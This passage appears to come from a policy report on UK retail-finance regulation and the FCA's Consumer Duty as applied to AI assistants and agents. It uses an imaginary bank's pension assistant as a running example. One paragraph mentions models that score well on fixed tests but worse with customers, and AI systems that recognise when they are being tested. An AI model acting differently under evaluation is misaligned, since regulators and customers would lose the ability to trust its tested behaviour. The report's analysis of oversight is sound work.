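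| **Result costly to measure** | Prescribe the means | Require firms to plan and monitor |

The bottom-right corner is the hard case, because regulators there don't know what to prescribe and can't tell whether it worked. Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators should instead impose a process duty, which makes firms study their own risks, since firms know their own operations better than any inspector. American meat processors, for instance, must identify each point at which contamination could enter, set a limit there, monitor it, and record what they did when something exceeded it. Laboratory tests alone aren't enough, because some meat has to ship before the results come back.

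Whether planning is enough depends on the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. *P*₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The firm plans, and then carries out the plan, when

$$E(M) - C > -P_1 \quad \text{and then} \quad M > -P_2$$

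If good plans usually pay for themselves, the regulator only needs to penalise firms that fail to plan. If good plans usually cost the firm money, the regulator must also make firms carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer think this second case is probably the most common.

Forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a $1 million saving. It is then worth $100,000 to the firm, which will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If planning also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, its expected value falls to minus $100,000. The penalty for not planning then has to outweigh that loss, and inspectors have to be able to recognise a plan designed to avoid finding the expensive hazard.

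### Whether planning requirements work

Three years after the food programme began, most fish processors had plans that broke the rules. In 2000 and 2001, officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. The government had inspectors in every meat plant, but they were not qualified to judge the plans.

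Yet food seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. The same problem arises in Massachusetts, which required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to carry them out, and reported an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. Many neighbouring states without comparable laws also beat the national average.

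*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) had a better design. Fourteen American states had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, so Bennear could compare changes at plants under the laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Toxic releases fell further at the plants that had to plan. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

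This is the best evidence that a process duty can change results, but it has two weaknesses. Plants report their own releases, and according to the same paper, closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Planning may also produce most of its benefit early, when a plant finds the cheapest ways to cut releases, so an initial fall is weak evidence that the tenth annual plan will cut them further.

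The disaster stories are weaker evidence than these studies. There are only a few of them, and scholars chose them because something went wrong, which leaves out performance-based codes that worked. We also can't observe what would have happened had New Zealand kept its old rules. The country changed its code, let in private certifiers and took up a new style of house within a few years, so no one can say how much each contributed to the leaks. The same Act produced good results on fire protection, where some witnesses told the inquiry that the government had been more active. That fits May's diagnosis, but it is only one comparison within one case. Britain, Japan and Australia adopted similar codes at around the same time, and a study of all four countries would be more useful than another account of the leaks.

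### The pension assistant

The imaginary bank's pension assistant meets some of Coglianese's conditions and fails others.

The regulator can define part of the result, such as whether an answer about cashing in a pension mentions the tax. But whether the customer should cash it in depends on her health, her debts and what she would do with the money, and for that question "good outcome" is no more precise than "undue dampness".

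Outcomes are harder to measure. Reading a transcript takes a few minutes, but the outcome may not be known for 20 years, which is longer than a leak takes to rot a frame. The bank will be tempted to measure complaints instead, but customers who don't know they were misled won't complain.

Monitoring is easier for the bank than it was for the EPA, because the bank can record every real conversation. A regulator can therefore inspect how the assistant behaves in use as well as in tests. It should do so, because a bank that picks whichever version scores best on a fixed set of test conversations may end up with one that does well on the test but less well with customers, even if nobody cheats. Some AI systems can also recognise when they are being tested. Reading real transcripts avoids much of both problems if the regulator chooses which ones to read.

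The FCA could easily repeat the bottle-cap mistake. If it counted missing tax warnings, the bank could have the assistant attach every possible warning to every answer. The bank would then score perfectly, but customers would stop reading the warnings.

Many banks may be alike in buying models from the same few developers, which would make prescribed methods more practical than they were in the food industry. But the technology is not yet stable. Regulators should therefore require planning and monitoring for the assistant as a whole, and prescribe results for the few things a reader can check, such as the tax warning.

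The Consumer Duty already requires monitoring and an annual board report. The experience of the American meat inspectors suggests that the FCA can't rely on these unless its staff can tell a serious analysis of an assistant's failures from a merely long one. Staff should look especially hard at combinations of changes. A bank might change the model in March, shorten the warnings in June and let the assistant start transfers in September. If it tested each change separately, it could remove its defences one at a time, as the builders did.

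A large bank will probably still exist when customers bring claims. A small start-up offering the same assistant may not, and a duty to deliver good outcomes would then leave its customers in the same position as many New Zealand homeowners, who had a good legal claim against a company that no longer existed. Insurance or a compensation fund could cover those customers' losses, but either would also give firms less reason to be careful unless the insurer or fund charged riskier firms more.

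## The enforcement record of broad duties in British retail finance

British financial firms have owed their customers a broad duty since December 2001, when the FSA's sixth principle required each firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". The FSA built its Treating Customers Fairly programme around that principle, and in 2006 it set out six outcomes for firms to aim at, including clear information, suitable advice and products that perform as customers expect. The Consumer Duty's four outcomes cover much of the same ground. Customers recovered a great deal of money under the older standard, but it took a long time.

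### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. Banks sold it alongside loans, credit cards and mortgages, mostly between 1990 and 2010, and the FCA later estimated that they had sold up to 64 million policies. Many buyers could never have made a successful claim, for instance because they were self-employed. Others thought they had to buy the policy to get the loan.

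The FSA began regulating these sales in January 2005. That September the charity Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a whole market, which the authorities must answer. In November the FSA reported poor selling practices. It had therefore identified the problem within a year of becoming responsible, although banks had by then been selling the policies for well over a decade. The FSA fined several firms, including Alliance & Leicester, which paid £7 million in October 2008. Large-scale repayment began only in 2011.

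Part of the delay came from a dispute over the legal force of broad standards. In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge past sales against its principles as well as its detailed rules. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court, arguing that a firm that had followed the specific rules could not owe compensation for breaching a general principle on the same subject. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2011, and by the end of 2019 firms had repaid more than £38 billion.

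PPI shows that a vague duty can support very large-scale compensation. But it was an easy case in one respect, because the policies were standard products and the same few faults recurred in millions of sales. Once the regulator had described a fault, firms could look for it in their files.

### Motor finance commissions

Car dealers often arrange the loans for the cars they sell. Under a "discretionary commission arrangement", the dealer could choose the customer's interest rate within a range and earned more by choosing a higher one. If a lender was willing to accept 5 per cent, the dealer might write 8 per cent into the agreement and keep a share of the difference, usually without the customer knowing.

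The FCA became responsible for consumer credit in April 2014 and announced a review of motor finance in 2017. In March 2019 it reported that these arrangements could be costing customers £300 million a year, and it banned them from January 2021. The ban was a rule that did not help customers who had already signed agreements. The FCA looked at their position again in January 2024, after the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, found in favour of two borrowers.

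The courts then had to decide which broad duty, if any, the dealers and lenders had breached. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal held that dealers who arranged loans owed their customers a duty of loyalty. The Supreme Court reversed this on 1 August 2025. It reasoned that a dealer is trying to sell a car at a profit and does not promise to put the buyer's interests first. There was therefore no fiduciary duty, and no liability for a secret commission on that basis.

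One of the three borrowers, Marcus Johnson, still won. When he bought a used Suzuki in 2017, the lender paid the dealer a commission of £1,650.95, or 55 per cent of the loan's total cost to him. The documents also hid the lender's right of first refusal on the dealer's customers. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a court can reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The Supreme Court found Johnson's relationship with the lender unfair and awarded him the commission with interest.

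"Unfair relationship" is as vague as "good outcome", and the Supreme Court decided Johnson's case by weighing its particular facts. The FCA could not do that for millions of people, so when it proposed a compensation scheme in October 2025, it converted the standard into tests a computer could apply, such as whether the commission exceeded 35 per cent of the cost of credit and 10 per cent of the loan. Kaplow's theory predicts that somebody will write a rule once the same question comes up millions of times.

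By June 2026 the scheme covered 12.1 million agreements at a cost of £9 billion, with an average payment of £829, according to Ingham (2026) in *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027*. The rule has also led to disputes, with lenders and a consumer group both challenging the scheme, as Jervis reported in *The wait for your car finance scandal compensation just got longer*. The Upper Tribunal, which hears such challenges, delayed its hearings to admit expert evidence and make the FCA explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*.

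The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders need not pay until it ends (Wraight, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, 2026). They may make early offers that match the scheme, but a customer who accepts one gives up any further claim (Wraight, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*, 2026). In late November, while preparing its defence, the FCA discovered that it had misclassified a group of loans used to set an interest-rate adjustment in the compensation formula (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026).

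The earliest loans in the scheme date from April 2007, so some borrowers will have waited about 20 years. Each loan has a written interest rate and a recorded commission that can be put into a formula. If an AI assistant gave a million customers differently worded answers, those answers would not provide such uniform data unless they shared a fault that software could find, such as a missing tax warning.

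### What the FCA has done under the Consumer Duty

The Duty took effect on 31 July 2023, and a year later for products no longer on sale, according to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024). The FCA told firms at the outset that it would give them time to adapt. It opened its first investigation in August 2024 and had six under way by January 2026. The FCA newsletter *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), published on 7 July, put the number at 11.

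Some of the official figures concern the Duty, while others cover everything the FCA does, including its work on fraud and insider dealing.

| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fines citing the Duty, January to 25 August 2026 | None of 14 | All published fines |
| Open investigations, July 2026 | 11 | Possible breaches of the Duty |
| Skilled-person reviews since July 2023 | About 30 | Reviews that refer to the Duty |
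| Restrictions and undertakings, 2025/26 | 382 | All subjects |
| Enforcement final notices, 2025/26 | 30 | All subjects |
| Fines, 2025/26 | £129 million | All subjects |
| Payments to customers and investors won through enforcement, 2025/26 | £82.1 million | All subjects |

A final notice is the document that completes a penalty or a ban. In a skilled-person review, the FCA has an outside expert examine a firm at the firm's expense.

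As of late August 2026, more than three years after the Duty began, no published penalty appears to be based on it. The FCA listed no completed case in the July newsletter on enforcing the Duty. It gives legal grounds for each of the 14 fines on its 2026 list, and none of those grounds is the Consumer Principle or the rules under it.

But that list is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve of the 14 fines fell on individuals, whereas the Consumer Principle binds firms. Individuals have a matching conduct rule, but none of the 12 fines cites that either. The other two fines fell on a merchant bank with poor controls against market abuse and an engineering group that had published misleading information. Neither case was about retail customers, so the Duty could not have featured in them.

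None of the 11 investigations is described as an AI case. Six involve insurers, over matters such as wrongly rejected claims and a travel policy from which the firm had allegedly removed useful features. Two involve claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers for a fee, and one of these faces allegations of forged signatures. The other three concern a wealth manager's high fees, a peer-to-peer lender's misleading communications, and a small advice firm that may not have carried out or documented checks that its service was fair value.

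The FCA acts far more often without an investigation. It reports 382 restrictions and undertakings in 2025/26, of which firms agreed to 369 and the FCA imposed 13. One fund manager could not show that it gave investors fair value or monitored their outcomes. It agreed to take no new investors and to stop drawing fees from its funds, and it is now in liquidation. In another case, feedback from the FCA was enough for a trading platform to stop accepting customers from two unauthorised firms.

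Supervision has also secured more money for customers than enforcement has. After the FCA reviewed how insurers valued vehicles, it expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, or roughly £740 each. The total is more than twice what all its enforcement work secured for customers and investors in 2025/26. The FCA also estimates that it saved people who pay for insurance monthly around £157 million a year by using the Duty's fair-value rules.

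It is hard to say how much of this the Duty achieved, because the FCA describes the vehicle review and similar interventions as using the Duty "or rules that work alongside it". Sarah Montgomery of the FCA gives a small example of this overlap in *The not-so-fine print* (2026). A financial adviser tried to charge a customer £800 for the time it spent handling a complaint. The FCA considered the charge both inconsistent with the Duty and unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which lets the FCA ask a court for an injunction. The adviser would probably have had to drop the charge even without the Duty.

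### Why customers complain instead of suing

Customers can sue firms over breaches of many of the FCA's detailed rules under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. After consulting in 2021, the FCA excluded the Consumer Duty from that right, partly because firms feared many lawsuits while they were still working out what the Duty required. Consumer advocates had argued that the threat of being sued would make firms take the Duty more seriously.

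The exclusion also limits mass compensation. Parliament allows the FCA to order an industry-wide scheme, like the one for motor finance, only where customers would have had a remedy in court. The FCA can base the motor scheme on unfair relationships because borrowers can sue over them. It could not base a scheme on the Duty alone. It can still require an individual firm to repay customers.

Suppose the imaginary bank's 58-year-old customer wants compensation because its pension assistant did not mention the tax. She can't sue for breach of the Duty or use the law on unfair relationships, which applies only to credit. She might have a claim in negligence, or under the detailed rules on advice if the answer legally counted as advice. Otherwise she can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

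The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking into account the law, the FCA's rules and guidance, and good industry practice. The ombudsman therefore considers the Duty when a complaint concerns events since it took effect. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the bank, which may have to pay several hundred thousand pounds in compensation. If she rejects it, she can still bring any claim she has in court.

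This route suits AI cases quite well, because the ombudsman can judge the answer from the transcript alone. But it depends on the customer noticing the omission and complaining. Time limits may also become a problem. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that complaints should normally expire ten years after the event, though the FCA could make exceptions, and bad pension advice can take longer than that to come to light.

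The lack of lawsuits also weakens the usual reply to the fair-warning objection, because there are hardly any court decisions to make the Duty more specific. Ombudsman decisions are published, but each settles a single dispute and does not bind later decisions.

The restrictions that firms agree with the FCA are even less informative. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, points out that users can't search the public register for firms under these restrictions, and that the FCA may remove an entry once the firm has fixed the problem. The law firm Linklaters complains that an entry shows only that the firm must improve, not what was wrong or why the FCA acted. A bank therefore couldn't learn from these entries how much testing its pension assistant needs.

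### What firms could show the FCA

In July 2026 the FCA published two reviews of how firms were meeting the Duty. *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) is based on a survey of 56 firms and a reading of board reports and other documents. *Products and services* (2026) is based mainly on an October 2025 survey of 38 firms, chosen to include different sizes and types of business.

The basic problem the monitoring review found was that some firms had never defined a good outcome. They had a broad statement and a list of statistics, but could not explain what a customer should experience at each stage or how the statistics would show whether that happened. Some used conversion rates, the share of people who go on to buy, as evidence of good outcomes. A conversion rate is a poor proxy for outcomes because a misleading sales page may well raise it.

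Unexplained thresholds seem to have been even more common, since the FCA reported them at "many" firms rather than "some". One firm had set limits for complaints, customer retention and the share of files that passed inspection, but couldn't consistently explain how it had chosen them. A dashboard that relies on such thresholds can show green without anyone knowing whether customers are being treated well.

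Firms were also bad at checking whether their remedies worked. One had found its live chat was unclear and customers had to keep coming back. It agreed to train staff and clarify who was responsible for each case, but later evidence showed it was still passing customers between agents. The products review described a lender that let customers rearrange their own repayments. The lender knew the option was popular but didn't know whether it had left borrowers better off.

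The products review also found a small firm that relied almost entirely on the number of complaints. Other firms defined the "target market" for their risky products too loosely to exclude unsuitable buyers. In the monitoring review, many boards appeared to approve reports without challenging them.

Some firms did much better. One checked its rejected applicants, found that certain paid websites were sending it people with too little income or savings, and ended its contracts with two of them. Another rewrote its explanation of cash-machine limits, and complaints about withdrawals fell by 45 per cent in three months. But the FCA's examples of good practice sometimes rely on the wrong measure. It praised a firm whose new chat service cut the average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes, which does not show whether the answers were correct.

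The reviews don't give the number of firms with each fault, so they can't establish how widespread the faults are. They do show that after three years of the Duty, some firms still hadn't defined what they were supposed to deliver. Most of these firms' products are far more predictable than a conversation with an AI assistant. A bank that can't say what a good outcome is for a savings account is unlikely to be able to define one for an assistant that discusses savings, debt and retirement in the same conversation.

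### Two explanations for the missing penalties

One explanation is that the Duty works through supervision, so fines are rarely necessary. *FCA enforcement of the Consumer Duty*, by Linklaters, reports that Therese Chambers, the FCA's co-head of enforcement, has said the regulator is very active "behind the scenes" even though it opens fewer investigations. The other explanation is that the Duty is hard to enforce. To fine a firm for bad outcomes, the FCA has to show what a prudent firm would have done differently, and a firm with good lawyers and extensive board papers can dispute that for years.

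At the FCA's recent pace, the expected number of Duty penalties by July 2026 is below one. The FCA closed 26 regulatory cases in 2025/26, of which only five had taken two years or less and 11 had taken more than five years. The oldest Duty investigation had been open for less than two years in July 2026. Even if all six Duty investigations under way in January had been running for two full years, that pace would imply about one completed case. Just over half of the cases the FCA closed in 2025/26, of all kinds, ended in enforcement action.

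This calculation is rough, partly because the FCA has been clearing old cases, which makes its typical pace look slower. It has also completed ten operations in 16 months or less since July 2024. Still, zero penalties so far is about what one would expect whether the Duty is easy or hard to enforce. Zero penalties by 2029 would be much stronger evidence that it is hard to enforce.

There is some evidence for supervision, but most of it comes from the FCA's estimates of its own success. The count of 382 interventions is also weak evidence, because it could reflect an alert regulator or widespread misconduct. Firms may agree to restrictions because the FCA is right or because fighting it would cost more. No firm challenged an FCA-imposed restriction in the Upper Tribunal in 2025/26, which fits either explanation.

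The most useful evidence would be a contested case against a firm whose paperwork was in order but whose customers did badly. The current investigations include easier cases, such as forged signatures, which are wrong under any rulebook, and a missing fair-value assessment, which is a failure of process. If the FCA wins only cases like these, the Duty's broad requirement of good outcomes will have added little to the older law. It would also help to know why the FCA drops cases, because repeated failure to prove what a prudent firm would have done would suggest a weakness in the standard itself, whereas a shortage of investigators would not.

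The FCA could test the supervision theory more directly by reviewing a random sample of customer files each year from firms it has never investigated. If firms are improving because they expect the FCA to intervene, serious mistreatment should become rarer at these firms too. If it falls only at firms the FCA has already investigated, the FCA is correcting mistreatment after it happens, and the Duty is doing little to prevent it.

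AI may provide an early test of how the FCA enforces the Duty. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, and that lawyers expect it to take action. If the FCA deals with these failings through private agreements, other firms will learn very little about what the Duty requires of an AI system. They would learn more from a published decision with reasons, even one against a single firm.

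## What regulators and firms report about AI under the Consumer Duty

The FCA has not published a Consumer Duty penalty over an AI system, so the fullest account of how the Duty applies to AI comes from a consultation. Sheldon Mills spent the first half of 2026 asking firms, technology companies and consumer groups how AI might change retail finance by 2030, and whether the FCA's framework could handle those changes. In July, he concluded that the framework was sound, but he expected the Duty to become hard to apply once AI systems act continuously and people only observe them.

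### The evidence behind the Mills Review

Mills received 140 written submissions. They broadly supported keeping the Duty, and no firm asked him to change the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Firms wanted clearer guidance on how to comply.

Firms have their own reasons for saying this. A bank may well prefer a broad duty that customers can't enforce in court to detailed rules that could delay a product launch. It also gains from guidance, because a firm that has followed guidance is harder to punish. Still, firms are more believable when they admit to their regulator that they are unsure what the law requires than when they praise the law.

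Mills also had a stake, since the FCA's board commissioned his review and he had helped to build the Consumer Duty. He is frank about the Duty's weak points, but an outsider might have been more critical. For most findings, he doesn't say how many respondents agreed.

Consumers' use and views of AI are better documented. In April 2026 the research firm Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts. Of those who handled at least some of their own finances, 16 per cent already used AI to help. Fewer people were willing to use AI as it took on more: 36 per cent would use AI that assists them, 30 per cent AI that acts with their permission, and 20 per cent AI that acts by itself within goals they have set. A quarter said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. Participants in eight focus groups in London and Leeds also wanted to stay in charge.

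The sample was so large that the fall from 36 to 20 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. But people were judging descriptions of products that most of them had never used, so their answers may not reliably predict what they would do if their bank offered them a real agent.

### Five human roles

Mills sorts uses of AI by what is left for the human to do, citing a scheme that Feng and colleagues published in 2025. Here are the five roles, applied to the imaginary bank's pension assistant:

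- Operator: the customer uses the AI as a tool, for instance to explain a charge on her pension.
- Collaborator: she and the AI compare pensions together, and she refines the comparison as they go.
- Consultant: the AI takes the lead. It draws up a plan to combine her three pensions and asks for her preferences.
- Approver: the AI prepares the transfer and she authorises it.
- Observer: the AI moves money within limits she set earlier, and she checks the log afterwards.

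The names describe the human's role, so the "consultant" is the customer, whom the AI consults. Mills doesn't expect every service to reach the observer stage. He rates how well five parts of the regulatory framework would work for each role.

| Regime | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
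| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Advice and guidance boundary | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Potential arbitrage |
| Regulatory perimeter | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Potential mismatch |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Potential system-level failure |

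The perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that don't. Operational resilience, which means keeping important services running, comes under strain first because many firms depend on the same few AI and cloud providers, and one failure could disrupt them all at once. "Arbitrage" here means doing the work of a regulated adviser without being one.

The right-hand side of the table is mostly forecast, because Mills had little experience of the observer role to draw on. He said more than half of the respondents to an industry survey were piloting or deploying agentic AI, but mostly in limited uses with human oversight.

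Mills rates the Duty effective for the operator role because firms can measure good outcomes by established methods. That rating looks generous, since the FCA reported in the same month that some firms had never defined a good outcome, even for ordinary products. "Effective" can only mean that the law fits the situation, not that firms are complying with it.

The spectrum is also hard to apply because it includes only one human, while a bank's AI system usually involves two. A customer who asks the pension assistant a question is the operator, because she reads the answer and decides what to do. The bank's staff are observers, because they set limits and look at logs but do not read the answer before she does. The same conversation therefore belongs in the first column for the customer and the last column for the bank.

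The 58-year-old who cashed in her pension after the assistant failed to mention the tax made every decision herself and still lost money. A bank that looked only at her role would conclude that its assistant raised no special problem under the Duty. Firms and supervisors would do better to place each system on the spectrum twice, once for the customer's role and once for the staff's.

### Why delegation strains the Duty

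Mills's first reason concerns consent. Suppose a customer tells an agent in January to keep her savings wherever they earn most. If it reviews five accounts every day, it will make 1,825 decisions in a year. She agreed to the aim, but she can't have considered more than a few of those decisions. By autumn she may be buying a house and need the cash, while the best-paying account may lock it away for two years. Her consent in January doesn't settle whether moving her savings there is in her interest.

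Customer understanding becomes harder to test as well. A bank can test a leaflet by asking 200 people what it means, but it can't do that with an explanation that the assistant writes once, for one customer. When an agent makes the decisions, it is also unclear whether the customer has to understand every transaction or only the authority she has given. Respondents asked Mills for clearer interpretation on consent and evidence, and he passed the request on to the FCA.

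Mills warns that AI may make it harder to tell harmless personalisation from charging people more for nothing extra. Suppose an insurer quotes one customer £300 and another £360 for the same cover. The extra £60 may reflect a higher risk of a claim, or a prediction that the second customer won't shop around. Since January 2022, an FCA rule has stopped home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The rule doesn't stop them from charging new customers more because a model predicts they will probably be loyal. The Duty's fair value requirement does cover this, provided that someone can find out why the customer was charged more.

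Mills also expects trouble with products, because models trained on past decisions may repeat past bias against some groups. He thinks firms may still need people to provide support with complex or sensitive problems.

An agent can at least log all 1,825 decisions and the instructions it was following, which is more than most banks keep about a conversation in a branch. The firm will often have plenty of records but lack a way to judge them, because no two customers receive the same series of decisions and there is no ready comparison to show whether either did well.

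### What senior managers have to do

The Senior Managers Regime makes a named person answerable for each key area of a financial firm. The FCA approves these people, and a formal statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules, the FCA can act against the manager in charge of that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

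Mills sees this as a safeguard in a race to deploy AI. A bank may decide that the likely fines are worth paying, but a manager who could lose their career is less likely to take that risk.

"Reasonable steps" is itself a standard. A manager can decide how much testing a new model needs, which actions require human approval, and how many errors should lead the bank to switch the assistant off. The standard doesn't require a manager to read a million conversations a month or explain why a model chose one word over another, which no manager could do.

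Suppose the head of pensions learns in March that the assistant omits the tax in one of every 200 answers about cashing in a pension. If 20,000 customers a month ask that question, about 100 of them get a misleading answer. If she leaves the assistant running until an update in June, about 300 customers will have been misled. It will hardly help her that nobody could explain the fault, because she knew how often it happened and could have stopped it. If instead the omission began when the developer changed the model overnight, and the bank's daily checks caught it the next morning, she would have a good defence.

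So the regime can still work when an AI system is opaque, though opacity can make it harder to apply. Mills worries about cases where the FCA can't tell who was responsible in practice, or where the manager had no meaningful control. Many firms told him that they have little visibility into, or influence over, the models they buy. He hopes that more explainable models and better testing tools will narrow this gap. They may, but managers can't rely on that today.

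Mills warns that human approval adds little protection when reviewers are overloaded, badly informed or too trusting. An employee who approves 400 proposed transfers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one, even without a break. A manager who cites human approval as a reasonable step should therefore expect to be asked how often reviewers reject a proposal.

### Assistants outside the FCA's remit

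The Duty binds only firms that the FCA regulates, and the FCA regulates by activity. A business needs authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, such as giving personal investment advice, in a commercial and continuing way. The Treasury defines this regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes to it.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this scheme badly. A customer can tell one of them her age, pensions and debts and get an answer much like the bank's. If that answer leaves out the tax, she has no formal route to compensation, whereas she could complain to the ombudsman if the bank's assistant left it out. Only 40 per cent of the people in the survey knew that there is no such route for general-purpose assistants.

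The review's main evidence of actual harm also concerns AI that informs people rather than AI that acts for them. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told Mills about multiple cases of people making poor financial decisions based on inaccurate or incomplete information from AI. He doesn't say how many cases there were or which tools the people had used. Even so, these reports are better evidence than a forecast about autonomous agents, and they concern the kind of use he rates as the least strained.

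Regulated firms complained to Mills that they can't offer help as personal as their unregulated rivals can. They have a commercial interest in saying this, but strictness does have a drawback. If a cautious bank makes its assistant refuse a question about cashing in a pension, the customer can ask a general-purpose assistant within seconds, and she will have less protection there than if the bank had answered.

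Mills recommended that the FCA examine how people use these assistants for their finances and finish within three to six months. He had seen no sign of technology firms making finance a core business. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that by November the FCA was in talks with companies that wanted to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers.

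### What regulators published in late 2026

*AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from supervision, contact with industry and the regulator's AI Lab. The lab's schemes include AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in live use with the FCA's support. Firms volunteer for this scheme and are probably more careful than average, so their experience can show what good practice looks like but not how common poor practice is.

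According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) reports that one of the dangers the examples raise is relying too heavily on AI providers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) adds that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work.

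The FCA then issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The four work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), sets out how existing law applies to these agents and what each regulator is doing about them.

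Two weeks later the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expected of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that some firms had come to them early but others had not been consistently early or open. This makes a system of broad duties harder to run, because a regulator that leaves the details to firms needs to hear about a new product before it reaches customers, and has fewer detailed rules to rely on if firms don't tell it.

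The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if somebody else built it. Albu explains that they must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

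The statement also covers customers who use their own AI agents to deal with the bank. The bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities would follow, but leaves the decision to them. A bank may lose customers if it refuses these payments, but accepting them exposes it to a liability of unknown size.

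Technology companies received a blunter message that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, oversimplifies by placing the threshold for authorisation where an agent stops informing and starts acting. A product that only talks may also need authorisation, because Albu lists financial advice among the activities that might require it.

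### Whether the examples are turning the Duty into rules

The FCA's examples of poor practice aren't rules, because the FCA would still have to show a breach of the Duty or some other requirement. But firms can come to treat them as rules. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny, so it advises firms to map each AI use against the examples and have evidence ready, much as a compliance department would do with a list of rules. Black described the same effect with the FSA's speeches and papers.

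The FCA's statements so far are too general to count as rules. On 30 November it said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). A rule would set the limit, for example by barring an agent from moving more than £500 without asking. Without one, the bank has to choose the figure, and a supervisor could later disagree with it. Likewise, a warning against relying too heavily on one provider leaves unclear whether a bank needs a second model on standby.

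It is more likely that the outcome-based duty will become a set of process duties. It is much easier for a bank to prove that it mapped its systems, recorded its controls and briefed its board than to prove that its customers did well. If supervisors accept proof of process, firms will produce more of it. Reed and colleagues argue that guidance in general has this effect. Signs of such a change would include supervisors asking for the system map before customer transcripts, and penalties for missing documents in cases where nobody examined what customers had been told.

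The FCA can update its examples quickly, which is still a clear advantage for a bank trying to comply. It updated its October page on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it. To make a rule, it normally has to consult and publish a cost-benefit analysis, and several AI models may be released in the meantime. But if firms treat the examples as binding, the FCA will in effect have made rules without anyone testing their cost.

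### The case for AI-specific rules

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. It said this approach exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. LawFuel notes that the committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year. The October examples met that deadline, but they are looser than the guidance the committee had asked for.

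Guidance leaves the broad duty in place, but some critics would go further and write rules specifically for AI, as the European Union has done. Its AI Act places extra obligations on high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and some insurance underwriting. Mills says this approach offers greater legal certainty but is complicated to combine with existing financial rules. He compares the two regimes as written, so we can't tell from his comparison which leaves borrowers better off.

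The FCA says its existing framework already covers AI, so it doesn't need AI-specific rules. Mills agrees that it should not rush to write any. The pace of new models supports this view, since a rule about testing methods could be out of date before it took effect. Firms in effect want both the flexibility of a standard and the certainty of a rule. They welcome the FCA's position, but according to LawFuel they have also found it hard to work out how the framework applies to new and untested uses.

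They could have some of both, because not every rule about AI depends on the model. Mills suggests that customers should be able to limit and withdraw the authority they give an agent, and that its actions should be traceable. Rules could require a spending limit chosen by the customer, a way to stop the agent at once, and a record of what it did and on whose authority. These rules would still apply when the model changed, and inspectors could easily check whether firms followed them. The Duty would still cover whether the agent's choices were good for the customer.

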